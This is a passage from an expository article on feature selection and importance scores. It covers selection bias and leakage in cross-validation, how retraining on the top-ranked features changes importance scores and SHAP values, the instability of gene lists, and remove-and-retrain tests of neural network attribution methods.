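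In some tests they used Fisher's linear discriminant, which classifies samples by a weighted sum of gene levels, and added genes one at a time. In others they used a support vector machine with recursive elimination. They computed the error once with genes selected using all the samples and once with genes selected again inside each training fold.

| Data and model | Genes chosen on all samples | Genes chosen in each training fold |
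|---|---|---|
| Colon, Fisher's discriminant | 6.5% (three genes) | About 15% (eight or more genes) |
| Leukemia, Fisher's discriminant | 0% (three genes) | About 5% |
| Colon with shuffled diagnoses, support vector machine | Near 0% (128 genes) | 40% to 45% |

The last row is a real-data version of the random-number example. Ambroise and McLachlan shuffled the diagnoses 20 times, so that the genes contained no information about them, and the uncorrected error was still almost zero. Even with eight genes it was only around 10%. The corrected error was about what guessing in proportion to the sizes of the two classes would give.

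An earlier team had tried to avoid the problem by splitting the colon samples into training and test sets 200 times and averaging the test errors. They reported an error of 10.7% with three genes. But they had chosen the genes using all the samples before making the splits, so each test set had already influenced the model.

For the support vector machine trained on all the samples, Ambroise and McLachlan estimated the bias at 10 to 15 percentage points for colon tissue and 2 to 3 for leukemia. The bias was smaller for leukemia because its two types are easier to tell apart. When most features give nearly perfect predictions, luck can't lower the error much further.

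In the corrected results, the support vector machine's error stayed nearly constant as recursive elimination removed genes, until about 64 were left, and then rose sharply. Selection hardly improved accuracy, but it made possible a test that measures far fewer genes.

### Leakage in published studies

Selection bias is one form of data leakage, in which information that should be unavailable during training improves a model's apparent accuracy. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) collected 20 reviews of machine learning in scientific research, which found errors in 329 papers across 17 fields. A genomics review found problems in 23 of 41 papers, and a neuropsychiatry review found them in 53 of 100. By mid-2024, Kapoor and Narayanan's continuing survey listed 648 papers in 30 fields, according to *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026).

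These totals include many kinds of leakage, such as duplicate cases in the training and test data, so they aren't counts of selection bias. The survey collects reviews that found problems, so the totals also don't give the error rate of science as a whole. But they show that peer review often misses leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan also re-examined studies that predict civil wars and found that leakage explained every claim that complex models were better than logistic regression. They could not have found any of these errors just by reading the papers.

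Roth measured the effect by running correct and faulty versions of the same analysis on 2,047 public datasets. Choosing features on all the rows made almost no difference on typical datasets, which had a median of about 1,900 rows and 18 features. In 49 datasets with more than one feature for every ten rows, it raised the AUC by 0.018 on average. This fits the arithmetic above. The colon data, with 32 genes for every sample, are a far more extreme case.

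Using test results to choose among several versions of a model caused more bias in Roth's experiments, raising the AUC by 0.040 on average and inflating it in 92% of datasets. Top-*k* retraining carries the same risk when the analyst ranks features correctly on the training rows but uses the test rows to choose *k*. *Very Important Pool (VIP) genes* describes this as a less severe bias than choosing the features on all the data. That is true for thousands of genes, but Roth's results suggest that choosing *k* on the test rows can cause the larger bias when a table has few features and many rows.

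To see how choosing *k* biases the result, suppose that models of ten different sizes all have a true error of 20%, and that each estimate has a standard error of 3 percentage points. If the estimates are independent, the lowest of the ten will average about 15.4%. In practice the bias is smaller, because models of neighboring sizes share most of their features, so their estimated errors are correlated.

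Out-of-bag error has the same problem once an analyst has used it to choose features. Díaz-Uriarte and Alvarez de Andrés warn of this in *Gene selection and classification of microarray data using random forest*. They choose the gene set by out-of-bag error but estimate its accuracy by repeating the whole procedure on resampled data.

### Selection inside each training fold

The remedy is to treat the ranking and the choice of *k* as part of training, and to repeat both whenever the training rows change. *Pseudo-code for the two-level external cross-validation scheme* sets out such a procedure for gene data. With cross-validation at both levels, it works as follows:

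1. Divide the rows into ten folds and set one aside.
2. Divide the other nine into inner folds. For each inner split, rank the features on the inner training rows, train a model at each candidate size and measure its error on the inner test rows.
3. Choose the *k* with the lowest average error.
4. Rank the features again on all nine folds, keep the top *k* and train a model on them.
5. Measure this model's error on the fold from step 1.
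6. Repeat for each of the ten folds and average the errors.

To get the final model, the analyst applies steps 2 to 4 to all the rows. The average from step 6 estimates how well models built this way predict new cases. It doesn't describe one particular set of features, because each fold may select a different set. With thousands of genes, Ambroise and McLachlan expect these sets to share only a few genes with the final model's set.

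The method takes a lot of computation. On the prostate data, the schedule of Díaz-Uriarte and Alvarez de Andrés needs about 36 forests for a single run. With ten folds at both levels, the analyst must run it 11 times for each outer fold and 11 more times for the final model, for a total of 121 runs, or nearly 4,400 forests. The runs don't depend on one another's results, so they can be done in parallel.

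A single held-out test set takes less computation than cross-validation, and it is valid if the analyst doesn't touch it until the end. But in a small study it leaves fewer rows for training. *Prediction error estimation* reports that when researchers choose from thousands of features, a single split gives a seriously biased estimate in small samples, while ten-fold cross-validation is among the least biased methods. Ambroise and McLachlan also recommend ten folds over leaving out one sample at a time, which gives a less biased estimate but one that can vary widely from one dataset to another.

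Some steps can be done outside the folds without serious harm. In Roth's experiments, preparing the data on all the rows, for example by rescaling the features, never inflated the AUC by as much as 0.005. Steps that use the outcome to decide which features to keep need the most care.

An analyst can check whether a procedure leaks by repeating the test that Ambroise and McLachlan used. This involves shuffling the outcomes several times and, after each shuffle, rerunning every step from the first ranking to the final error estimate. If the reduced models still appear to predict much better than chance, the test rows have influenced the selection.

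## What retraining on the top features does to the explanation

A reduced model can do well on a sound test of accuracy and still mislead people about which features matter. Retraining produces a different model, which uses each kept feature partly as a proxy for the dropped features correlated with it.

### New scores after dropping a feature

In the earlier formula, $y = x_1 + x_2 + \text{noise}$, with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, $x_1$ has a permutation score of 2. If an analyst drops $x_2$ and retrains, the squared error rises by only 0.19, because the coefficient of $x_1$ increases from 1 to 1.9, which makes up for most of the loss of $x_2$. The score of $x_1$ becomes 2 × 1.9² = 7.22, almost as high as the 7.6 from permuting both features together in the full model.

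A feature with no effect of its own can gain importance in the same way. If $y$ depends only on $x_2$, $x_1$ scores 0 in the full model. After the analyst drops $x_2$ and retrains the model, $x_1$ becomes a proxy for it, with a coefficient of 0.9 and a score of 1.62.

| | $y$ depends on both, full model | $y$ depends on both, $x_2$ dropped | $y$ depends on $x_2$, full model | $y$ depends on $x_2$, $x_2$ dropped |
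|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of $x_1$ | 1 | 1.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Permutation score of $x_1$ | 2 | 7.22 | 0 | 1.62 |
| Rise in error from removing $x_1$ | 0.19 | 3.61 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Error of the model | 1 | 1.19 | 1 | 1.19 |

Every score in the table is correct for its model. The full model's score for $x_1$ measures its reliance on $x_1$ when $x_2$ is also available, while the reduced model's score measures its reliance on $x_1$ as a stand-in for both features.

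Accuracy doesn't distinguish the two cases, because dropping $x_2$ worsens it by 0.19 in each. Even unlimited data on $x_1$ and $y$ might not help. If the features and noise are normally distributed, the formula $y = 2.11x_2 + \text{noise}$, with a noise variance of 0.34, produces the same relationship between $x_1$ and $y$ as the original formula. Someone who sees only the reduced table can't tell whether $x_1$ has a real effect.

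An analyst who ranked features using the ideal model would keep $x_2$ in the second case, since $x_1$ scores zero. In practice, an analyst may drop $x_2$ because it is expensive to measure or because it ranks second in a cluster of correlated columns. In the earlier example of hospitals that assess unborn babies, clean floors could become a top predictor of correct diagnoses once the column for staff training is removed.

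Retraining can also reverse the direction of an effect. Suppose that $x_1$ has a coefficient of 1, and that ten other features each have a coefficient of −0.3 and a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$, and are related to one another only through $x_1$. The full model gives $x_1$ a score of 2 and each of the others a score of 0.18. If an analyst retrains the model on $x_1$ alone, its coefficient becomes 1 − 10 × 0.3 × 0.9 = −1.7. The error rises by 0.17, which is small compared with the variance of 3.06 that all the features explain together. The score of $x_1$ rises to 5.78, but permutation scores don't indicate the direction of an effect, so the ranking doesn't show that the model now predicts lower outcomes for higher values of $x_1$.

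### A needed feature with SHAP values of zero

Many analysts rank features by their average absolute SHAP value instead of by permutation importance. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) prove that a small average doesn't mean a model can do without the feature, even if the SHAP value is exactly zero in every row of the data.

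In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' counterexample, a model has two features, and the real data points form a ring. The model's predictions on the ring clearly depend on both features, yet the first feature has a SHAP value of zero at every point of it. This happens because computing SHAP values requires running the model on artificial combinations of feature values, many of which fall off the ring, and the predictions there can offset the feature's effect on the ring. Because SHAP values are weighted sums of a model's predictions, the researchers could use a linear program, an optimization method, to search for predictions that produced this result.

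A smaller example shows how the effects cancel. Let $x_1$ take the values 1 to 4 and $x_2$ the values A and B. In the data, 1 and 2 occur only with A, and 3 and 4 only with B, all equally often. The table gives the model's predictions, with asterisks for combinations that never occur.

| | $x_1 = 1$ | $x_1 = 2$ | $x_1 = 3$ | $x_1 = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2$ = A | −1 | 1 | 3* | −3* |
| $x_2$ = B | 3* | −3* | −1 | 1 |

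Suppose the predictions for real rows are always correct. Then the outcome is −1 when $x_1$ is odd and 1 when $x_1$ is even, so $x_2$ adds no information about the outcome once $x_1$ is known.

With two features, the SHAP value of $x_1$ is the average of the change in the expected prediction from learning $x_1$ first and the change from learning it after $x_2$. Take the row with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2$ = A. Learning $x_1$ first moves the expected prediction from 0 to 1, the average of −1 and 3. Learning it after $x_2$ moves the prediction from 0 to −1. The changes cancel, as they do in the other three real rows, so SHAP credits the whole prediction to $x_2$. But a model retrained on $x_2$ alone would predict 0 for every row, and the squared error would rise from 0 to 1, the full variance of the outcome.

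### When discarding is safe

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a feature can be safely discarded if its SHAP value is zero throughout the extended support, their term for the set of all combinations of values that occur separately in the data. A feature's SHAP value is zero throughout this larger set exactly when the model's predictions there never depend on the feature. In the small example, $x_1$ has SHAP values of 2 or −2 at the artificial combinations, so including them raises its average absolute SHAP value from 0 to 1.

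An analyst can shuffle every column independently before computing the SHAP values. This creates the unrealistic rows that distort other importance scores, but they are useful here because the aim is to check that the model ignores the feature on every input the SHAP calculation might use.

Real scores are rarely exactly zero, so a second theorem covers small ones. It applies to a model with *d* features and predictions between 0 and 1. If a feature's average absolute SHAP value on the shuffled data is at most $\epsilon$, some function that doesn't use the feature differs from the model by a mean squared amount of less than $d^2\epsilon$. This guarantee is weak for models with many features. With 20 features, the bound is informative only if the average is below 0.0025, and guaranteeing a difference below 0.01 requires an average of at most 0.000025. The difference is also averaged over the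 shuffled rows, not the real ones. A similar result holds for KernelSHAP, the most common way of approximating SHAP values.

The corrected score can still keep features that a retrained model wouldn't need. In the small example, $x_2$ has an average of 1 on the shuffled data, the same as $x_1$. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say better methods exist for eliminating features, and offer theirs for people who already use SHAP for this purpose.

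Permutation importance detects $x_1$ in this example but wrongly ranks it below $x_2$. Shuffling $x_1$ raises the squared error by 6 and shuffling $x_2$ raises it by 8, although only $x_1$ is needed. A low score is more informative than a high one. For an ideal prediction rule under squared error, a feature's permutation score is the sum of three non-negative parts, one of which is the increase in error from removing the feature. Dropping one feature and retraining therefore can't raise the error by more than that feature's score.

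Dropping several features at once can remove information the model needs, even if each feature has a permutation score of zero. Suppose three columns of 0s and 1s are identical and the outcome equals their common value. A model that takes a majority vote of the three is always right. Shuffling any one column doesn't change the predictions, because the other two still agree, so all three have a permutation score of zero. An analyst who removed every zero-scoring feature in one step would lose all the information about the outcome. SHAP values do better here, since they also measure what each column adds when the others are unknown. If 0 and 1 are equally common, each column gets a SHAP value of 1/6 in a row where the outcome is 1.

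### Different gene lists with similar accuracy

When many features carry overlapping information, the top *k* may be only one of many feature sets that predict equally well, just as a Rashomon set contains many models that perform about equally well.

Cancer researchers encountered the problem early. In 2002, van 't Veer and colleagues published a list of 70 genes whose activity in a breast tumor predicted whether the cancer would spread within five years. Other groups published lists for similar purposes, but the lists had few genes in common. One list of 456 genes and another of 231 shared only 17.

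Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005), in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, asked whether differences between patients, laboratories and methods could explain this. They removed those differences by using one dataset and the original method, which ranked genes by their correlation with the outcome. After filtering, the data contained 5,852 genes from 96 patients. They trained classifiers on 77 patients and tested them on the other 19, using first the top 70 genes, then genes 71 to 140, and so on down the ranking.

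Seven other sets of 70 genes, including those ranked 701 to 770, predicted as well as the top 70. Ein-Dor and colleagues repeated the analysis with 1,000 random splits of the patients to check that this didn't depend on one split. In more than 70% of them, at least one lower-ranked set had training and test errors no higher than those of the top set. On average there were about four such sets.

With only 19 test patients, one extra mistake changes the error rate by five percentage points, so equal error rates don't prove that two gene sets are equally good. The conclusion that the top list isn't unique is still convincing, because 1,234 genes were associated with the outcome even after correcting for the number tested. Ein-Dor and colleagues warn against treating the top 70 as the main candidates for new drugs. Several genes with known roles in cancer ranked between 92nd and 502nd.

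Different gene lists can also give similar predictions for the same patient. *Concordance among Gene-Expression–Based Predictors for Breast Cancer* applied five published predictors to 295 tumor samples. Most of the predictors agreed closely on individual patients, even though their gene sets overlapped little. This suggests that the lists pick up much of the same signal through different genes.

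### Removing the top genes and retraining

Efron (2020), in *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution*, tested the importance of top-ranked genes by removing them. He divided the 102 men in the prostate cancer data described earlier equally between a training set and a test set. The first random forest made one error among the 51 test patients. It used 348 genes in at least one split, and Efron ranked these by importance. He then removed the highest-ranked genes and trained a new forest on the rest.

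| Top genes removed | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 348 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test errors among 51 men | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

After Efron removed all 348 genes, the new forest made no errors. It used 364 other genes, and when he removed those too, a third forest made one error.

The differences within the table mean little. In 100 random splits of the full data, the most common number of errors was two, so differences between zero and three could easily be due to chance. Efron ranked the genes by impurity-based importance rather than permutation importance. The main finding still holds, because the final forests predicted well without any gene that the first forest had used.

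Efron explains the result with a simplified model in which $N_0$ genes are useless and $N_1$ genes have the same small effect. A prediction rule can add up many weak signals, so accurate prediction is possible once $N_1$ is of the order of $\sqrt{N_0}$. Identifying the useful genes means telling each one apart from the noise, which requires $N_1$ to be of the order of $N_0$. Prediction can therefore succeed in data where no list of important genes is reliable.

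The lasso, a regression designed to select a few strong genes by setting most coefficients to zero, gave the opposite trade-off. It made 13 errors on the same test set. But when Efron applied it to all 102 men, the 29 genes it ranked highest differed strongly between patients and healthy controls, and he considered them useful indications of which genes matter.

The forests' high accuracy may also depend on how the data were split. When Efron trained on the men with the lowest ID numbers and tested on the others, a forest made 12 errors instead of one. He suspects that the researchers' methods changed slightly as they collected samples. If so, some of the weak signals were temporary, and we can learn little about how many genes are related to cancer from a forest's ability to replace one set of genes with another.

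### Are random features as good as selected ones?

Neekhra, Gupta and Chakrabarti (2025), in *On the (In)Significance of Feature Selection in High-Dimensional Datasets*, go further than Efron and conclude that any set of features is as good as any other. They trained random forests on small random subsets of features from 30 datasets, most of them genetic, and report that these models matched or beat those trained on all the features in 28 datasets. In one test, a model trained on 200 randomly chosen genes out of more than 54,000 was about as accurate as one trained on all of them, even though the training and test patients came from different lung cancer studies.

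The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because the count of 28 includes datasets where the random subset didn't match the full model but came within 5% of it. The paper is also inconsistent about which two datasets were failures. In the text, they are the text-classification and drug-activity datasets, but in the table, the drug-activity dataset is a success and a synthetic dataset is the second failure.

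Selected features usually beat a random set of the same size. In five of the paper's six comparisons with published gene lists, the two sets had equal numbers of genes, and the random set was 7 to 13 percentage points less accurate. Selection bias in the published figures could explain some of that gap. Neekhra and colleagues closed most of it by combining nine models trained on different random subsets, but such a combination can use far more genes than the published list. Their results show that a somewhat larger random set often predicts well, which undermines the claim that selected genes are uniquely important. Selection can still help someone who needs a very short list.

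### How stable is a top-*k* list?

Ein-Dor and colleagues also measured how much the top 70 depended on which patients were in the training set. They repeatedly chose 77 of the 96 patients and ranked the genes again. Any two of these groups had at least 58 patients in common, but their top-70 lists shared an average of only 33.7 genes. When the team drew the 77 with replacement, to imitate the differences between separate studies, the overlap fell to 12.2 genes. Two random lists would share fewer than one, so the rankings contained real information, but not enough to settle which genes belonged in the top 70.

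The cause is sampling error. The most significant genes had correlations of 0.3 to 0.5 with the outcome, and with 77 patients each correlation typically varied by about 0.1 between samples. Hundreds of genes had correlations that differed by less than that. Halving the error would take about four times as many patients.

Refitting a model on the same data can also change the list. *Local MDI+* (2025) trained five random forests with different random seeds and counted how many different features ranked among the highest for each prediction. The lists varied between forests under every method tested, though less under the paper's own method. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025) compared importance methods on many datasets and found them generally unstable. Some models with similar accuracy had rankings that differed considerably in stability, so a good test score is not evidence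 that the ranking would stay the same on a new sample.

A stable ranking is much easier to get with a few features and plenty of data. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) ranks 12 features that predict whether a student will answer a question correctly. Rankings from different parts of the data had an average correlation of 0.998 on one dataset and 0.993 on another, and changing the random seed made no measurable difference. The top three features were always the same. A stable ranking can still be wrong, though, because a proxy whose cause is missing from the data can come first in every sample.

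### RAMPART, a method for ranking the top *k*

Most methods score every feature and then sort the scores. Chen, Tang and Allen (2025), in *Top-k Feature Importance Ranking*, argue that this spends too much effort on features that no one will use. Laboratories can often test only a few dozen genetic variants, so the order near the top matters most. Their method, RAMPART, concentrates on that part of the ranking:

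1. Draw a small random sample of both rows and features, called a minipatch.
2. Train a model on it and rank its features with any importance measure.
3. Repeat with thousands of minipatches, and average each feature's rank over those that include it.
4. Discard the lower half of the features, and repeat the process with the rest until about *k* remain.

Without step 4, the method is called RAMP. Chen and colleagues prove that RAMP finds the correct order of the top *k* with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the number of minipatches is of the order of

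$$\frac{M^3}{m}\ln\frac{kM}{\delta},$$

where *M* is the total number of features and *m* the number in each minipatch. For RAMPART with *T* rounds, the same order of minipatches gives a probability of at least $1-\delta/2-\delta/T$. With $\delta = 0.05$ and five rounds, that is 96.5% instead of 95%. The formula is far from practical use. With 500 features and ten per minipatch, $M^3/m$ is 12.5 million, whereas the experiments with RAMP used 10,000 minipatches.

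The proof assumes no ties in the top *k*. It also assumes that a more important feature usually ranks above a less important one when both are in the same minipatch, and gets a better rank on average when they are in different minipatches. Finally, it assumes that correct orderings have wider margins than wrong ones.

The assumption about different minipatches can fail when features are strongly correlated. Suppose that $y$ depends on $x_2$ and, more weakly, on an independent feature $x_3$, while $x_1$ is only a proxy for $x_2$. If each minipatch contains ten of 500 features, $x_2$ is missing from about 98% of those that contain $x_1$. In nearly all of them, $x_1$ takes over the effect of $x_2$, as in the two-feature problem, and can rank above $x_3$, although its importance in the full model is zero. $x_1$ and $x_2$ appear together more often in later rounds, because fewer features remain,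 but $x_3$ may already have been eliminated. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that high correlation remains a challenge.

In the simulations used to test RAMPART, ten of 500 features affected the outcome, each with a different coefficient. RAMPART ranked them more accurately than SHAP values, permutation importance on held-out rows and the models' own importance measures. Its advantage was largest when the coefficients were far apart. Classifiers retrained on its top-ranked features also had the lowest test errors. The features were either independent or had a correlation of 0.5 with their neighbors, so the tests didn't include near-duplicates.

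Chen and colleagues also ranked 1,104 genes by how well they predicted the response of 259 cancer cell lines to a drug. They found earlier research linking all ten of RAMPART's top genes to the drug's biological pathway or to cancer. This is weak evidence, since many genes have some published link to cancer and the paper doesn't report a similar literature check for the other methods' lists. A standard statistical test is more persuasive. It showed that genes from two biological processes related to the drug's target were overrepresented in RAMPART's top ten, but showed no such pattern in the other methods' lists.

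### When a smaller model is easier to interpret

Dropping features doesn't always distort the explanation. If $x_2$ has an effect but is independent of $x_1$, removing it raises the error but leaves $x_1$ with a coefficient of 1 and an importance score of 2. If $x_2$ is pure noise, removing it loses no useful information and leaves less for the model to overfit.

Retraining also helps the explanation when two features are exact duplicates. When $y = x_1 + \text{noise}$ and $x_2$ is a copy of $x_1$, a model can give the first column any weight *w* and the second $1-w$ without changing a prediction on real rows. The score of $x_1$ is then $2w^2$, which ranges from 0 to 2 for weights between 0 and 1. Retraining without the copy fixes the weight at 1 and the score at 2. The remaining column now represents both copies, so a reader needs to know that the other one existed.

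Near-duplicate features cause both the benefit and the distortion. Suppose an analyst fits $y = x_1 + x_2 + \text{noise}$ to 100 rows, where the noise has variance 1.

| Correlation | Coefficient of $x_1$, both features | Standard error | Coefficient of $x_1$, $x_2$ dropped | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.23 | 1.9 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.99 | 0.10 |

When $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a correlation of 0.99, the full model's estimate of the coefficient on $x_1$ is so uncertain that another sample could easily put it near zero. The reduced model, which drops $x_2$, estimates this coefficient precisely, but the coefficient now reflects the combined effect of both features. Dropping $x_1$ instead would have given an equally precise coefficient for $x_2$.

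When features are independent, scores can stay steady even in a much weaker model. In one simulation by Lee and colleagues, cutting the table to ten features lowered the AUC to 0.62, but the impurity-based scores varied little between resamples and clearly separated features with adjacent ranks. Cutting the table to ten rows instead gave a slightly higher AUC of 0.68, but the scores varied widely and no longer separated the features.

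### What to report about dropped features

A study that presents a reduced model should report how many features it started with, how it ranked them and how it chose the number to keep. It should also report the accuracy of the full model, the reduced model and several random feature sets of the same size. If the random sets do nearly as well, the list is one convenient choice among many and should not be presented as a finding about the outcome.

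For each kept feature, readers also need its score in both models and a list of the dropped features strongly correlated with it. In the two-feature example, the report could give $x_1$'s score as 7.22 without $x_2$ and 2 with it, and the correlation between the features as 0.9. A table of how often each feature, or each cluster of correlated features, reaches the top *k* in resampled data would show how much of the list is due to chance.

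If the dropped columns are still available, the residual method of Wies and colleagues can help identify a proxy. With $x_2$ back in the table, the residual of $x_1$ scores 0.38 if $y$ depends on both features and 0 if $y$ depends on $x_2$ alone. Wies and colleagues caution that the method can't show which of two features is the better predictor, because each feature's result depends on the other features in the table.

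A fair accuracy test can support the claim that these ten features predict nearly as well as all 200. Calling them the ten most important features, or calling the other 190 irrelevant, requires separate evidence.

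## Retraining as a test of explanations for neural networks

Neural network researchers also retrain models on selected inputs, but often to judge the method that selected them. An image classifier takes in thousands of pixels, and an attribution method scores each pixel by how much it contributed to the network's prediction. Because nobody knows the correct scores, researchers commonly test a method by painting over the highest-scoring pixels, or deleting the highest-scoring words of a text, and measuring how far accuracy falls.

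Accuracy can fall after pixels are deleted for two reasons. The pixels may have carried information the network needed, or the network may fail because it wasn't trained on images with missing pixels, much as a forest extrapolates on shuffled rows. Sara Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large the second effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. (This is not the Hooker who wrote with Mentch.) They used ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labeled photographs, and a network that classified 76.7% of the test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy dropped to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5%, so most of the drop came from the unfamiliar images rather than from lost information.

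### Remove and Retrain

Their test, Remove and Retrain (ROAR), works as follows:

1. Train a network and score every pixel in every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring pixels with the dataset's average color.
3. Train a new network of the same design from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the explanation.
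5. Repeat with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels removed, training five networks each time.

Top-*k* retraining drops the same columns from every row, whereas ROAR deletes different pixels from each image, which later proved to be a weakness.

The team tested three basic attribution methods. Gradients measure how much the prediction changes when a pixel changes slightly. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a black image to the real one. Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient but blocks negative signals as they pass back through the network. The table shows the retrained networks' accuracy (%) with 90% of the pixels removed, on ImageNet and on collections of food and bird photographs.

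| Pixels removed by | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.7 | 84.5 | 66.7 |
| Random choice | 63.5 | 68.4 | 38.1 |
| Edge detector | 65.9 | 69.6 | 44.3 |
| Gradients | 66.8 | 78.4 | 56.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2 | 80.9 | 60.3 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.4 | 75.7 | 59.8 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (gradients) | 11.1 | 8.3 | 12.4 |
| VarGrad (gradients) | 10.4 | 15.7 | 9.2 |

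All three basic methods did worse than both random deletion and an edge detector that doesn't use the network, except that Guided Backpropagation was slightly better than random when only 10% was removed. SmoothGrad, which averages the scores from 15 noisy copies of an image, generally didn't help. But two variants of it did far better than random deletion. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

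Later tests on small images reproduced the failures. In *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), Integrated Gradients again did poorly, while Grad-CAM, which scores coarse regions of an image, did well. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that when pixels were removed according to Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of them were gone. But there is now good reason to doubt that these results show the explanations are bad.

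### Keeping the top-ranked pixels

Hooker's team also ran the opposite test, Keep and Retrain, which keeps the highest-scoring pixels and replaces the rest, so a better method should give higher accuracy. They judged it a poor way to tell methods apart, because most methods had similar results. But their results for Birdsnap are puzzling. The table gives the accuracy (%) of networks retrained on a tenth of the pixels.

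| Scores from | Highest-scoring tenth | Lowest-scoring tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 37.2 | 38.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 62.6 | 60.3 |
| SmoothGrad (Integrated Gradients) | 65.4 | 64.5 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (gradients) | 55.3 | 12.4 |

Models retrained on either the highest-scored or the lowest-scored tenth of pixels from Integrated Gradients do far better than models retrained on a random tenth. If the scores were meaningless, all three should do about equally well. Redundancy between neighboring pixels can't explain the difference, since a random tenth benefits from it too. The choice of pixels must somehow add information about the label.

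### How a deleted region reveals the label

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found one way ROAR can underrate a good explanation. Suppose a network must decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation marks the object, so ROAR deletes it. The retrained network can then get every answer right from the position of the hole, and ROAR rates the explanation as useless.

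Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If $C$ is the class, $M$ the mask of deleted pixels and $x'$ the image after filling in, then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x').$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The test is meant to measure only the first term on the right, the information in the remaining pixels. The second term is the information in the mask's shape, and the third cancels it only if the filled-in image hides where pixels were removed. Filling with a constant color doesn't hide this, so the third term is close to zero and the second counts in full.

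To see how much the shape reveals, the team trained a network on the masks alone, without pixel values. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, this network reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients. A network trained on the complete images reached 85%.

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, AAAI 2026) identifies a second route, through negative scores. Suppose 100 images show pointed ears, 60 of them foxes and 40 cats. The ears get positive scores in the fox images and negative scores in the cat images, because they suggest a fox. Deleting the highest-scoring parts of each image first removes the ears from the foxes and leaves them on the cats. Pointed ears are now more informative than before the deletion, because they occur only with cats and a retrained network can use them to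 identify those 40 cats with certainty.

This fits an observation in the original ROAR paper. Squaring the scores, which ranks pixels by the size of their scores and ignores the sign, improved every basic method and made each one slightly better than random deletion.

### Blurred explanations score better

Squaring doesn't explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did so much better than that. The two methods tend to remove whole objects, while the others remove scattered pixels. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, show that this difference in layout matters. On another set of bird photographs, a retrained network was 71% accurate after a random half of the pixels was deleted, but only 28% accurate after one random rectangle of the same area was deleted. Neither deletion used any knowledge of the network, so scattered random pixels are a weak standard of comparison.

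They then blurred existing explanations with a standard image filter. Blurring can't add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. They also prove that a better score can go with a less informative explanation. In one example, the label equals the first of two random bits, and the explanation marks the first bit for one model and the second bit for another. Retraining after deleting the marked bit gives 50% accuracy in the first case and 100% in the second. An explanation that always marks the first bit gives 50% in both cases, the best possible ROAR result, even though it doesn't depend on the model.

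### Better filling-in

To make deleted pixels harder to detect, Rong and colleagues replace each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbors, giving direct neighbors a weight of 1/6 and diagonal ones 1/12, and add a little noise. Where neighboring pixels are also missing, they solve the equations for all the missing pixels together.

They tested eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10. When they filled deleted pixels with a constant color, the ranking of methods from deleting the most important pixels first was unrelated to the ranking from deleting the least important first (a correlation of −0.01). With the new filling, the correlation rose to 0.61. The rankings with and without retraining also became similar, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders of deletion, so the team dropped the retraining. Their method, Remove and Debias (ROAD), took 33 seconds per attribution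 method instead of 65 minutes.

Agreement between two rankings doesn't prove either is right, and all eight methods were variants of two methods. ROAD also doesn't solve the layout problem. Song and colleagues found that blurring improved ROAD scores in 78 of 81 comparisons.

### Brief fine-tuning

Cai and colleagues keep the highest-scoring pixels, which avoids the problem of negative scores. Instead of fully retraining a network, they fine-tune the explained network by training it briefly. Their fastest version freezes every layer except the last and uses a tenth of the data for a tenth of the usual time, which makes it about 100 times as fast as retraining.

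An extended version of the paper, *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025), gives the full results. These are the accuracies (%) on CIFAR-10 with 90% of the pixels replaced:

| Test | Random choice | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove and retrain (lower is better) | 63.3 | 74.1 | 84.2 | 79.5 |
| Keep and retrain (higher is better) | 63.3 | 72.6 | 83.5 | 83.9 |
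| Keep and fine-tune the last layer (higher is better) | 19.1 | 19.8 | 23.9 | 31.6 |

The researchers treat Integrated Gradients' first-place ranking as evidence for the new tests, because its theory would predict that result. That argument is partly circular, since the tests are meant to find out which method is best. SmoothGrad's highest- and lowest-ranked tenths of pixels also gave nearly the same accuracy under full retraining, which suggests that the choice of pixels still reveals the label when the test keeps the top-ranked ones. Freezing the hidden layers should make this information harder to exploit, but the researchers don't test a network on the masks alone.

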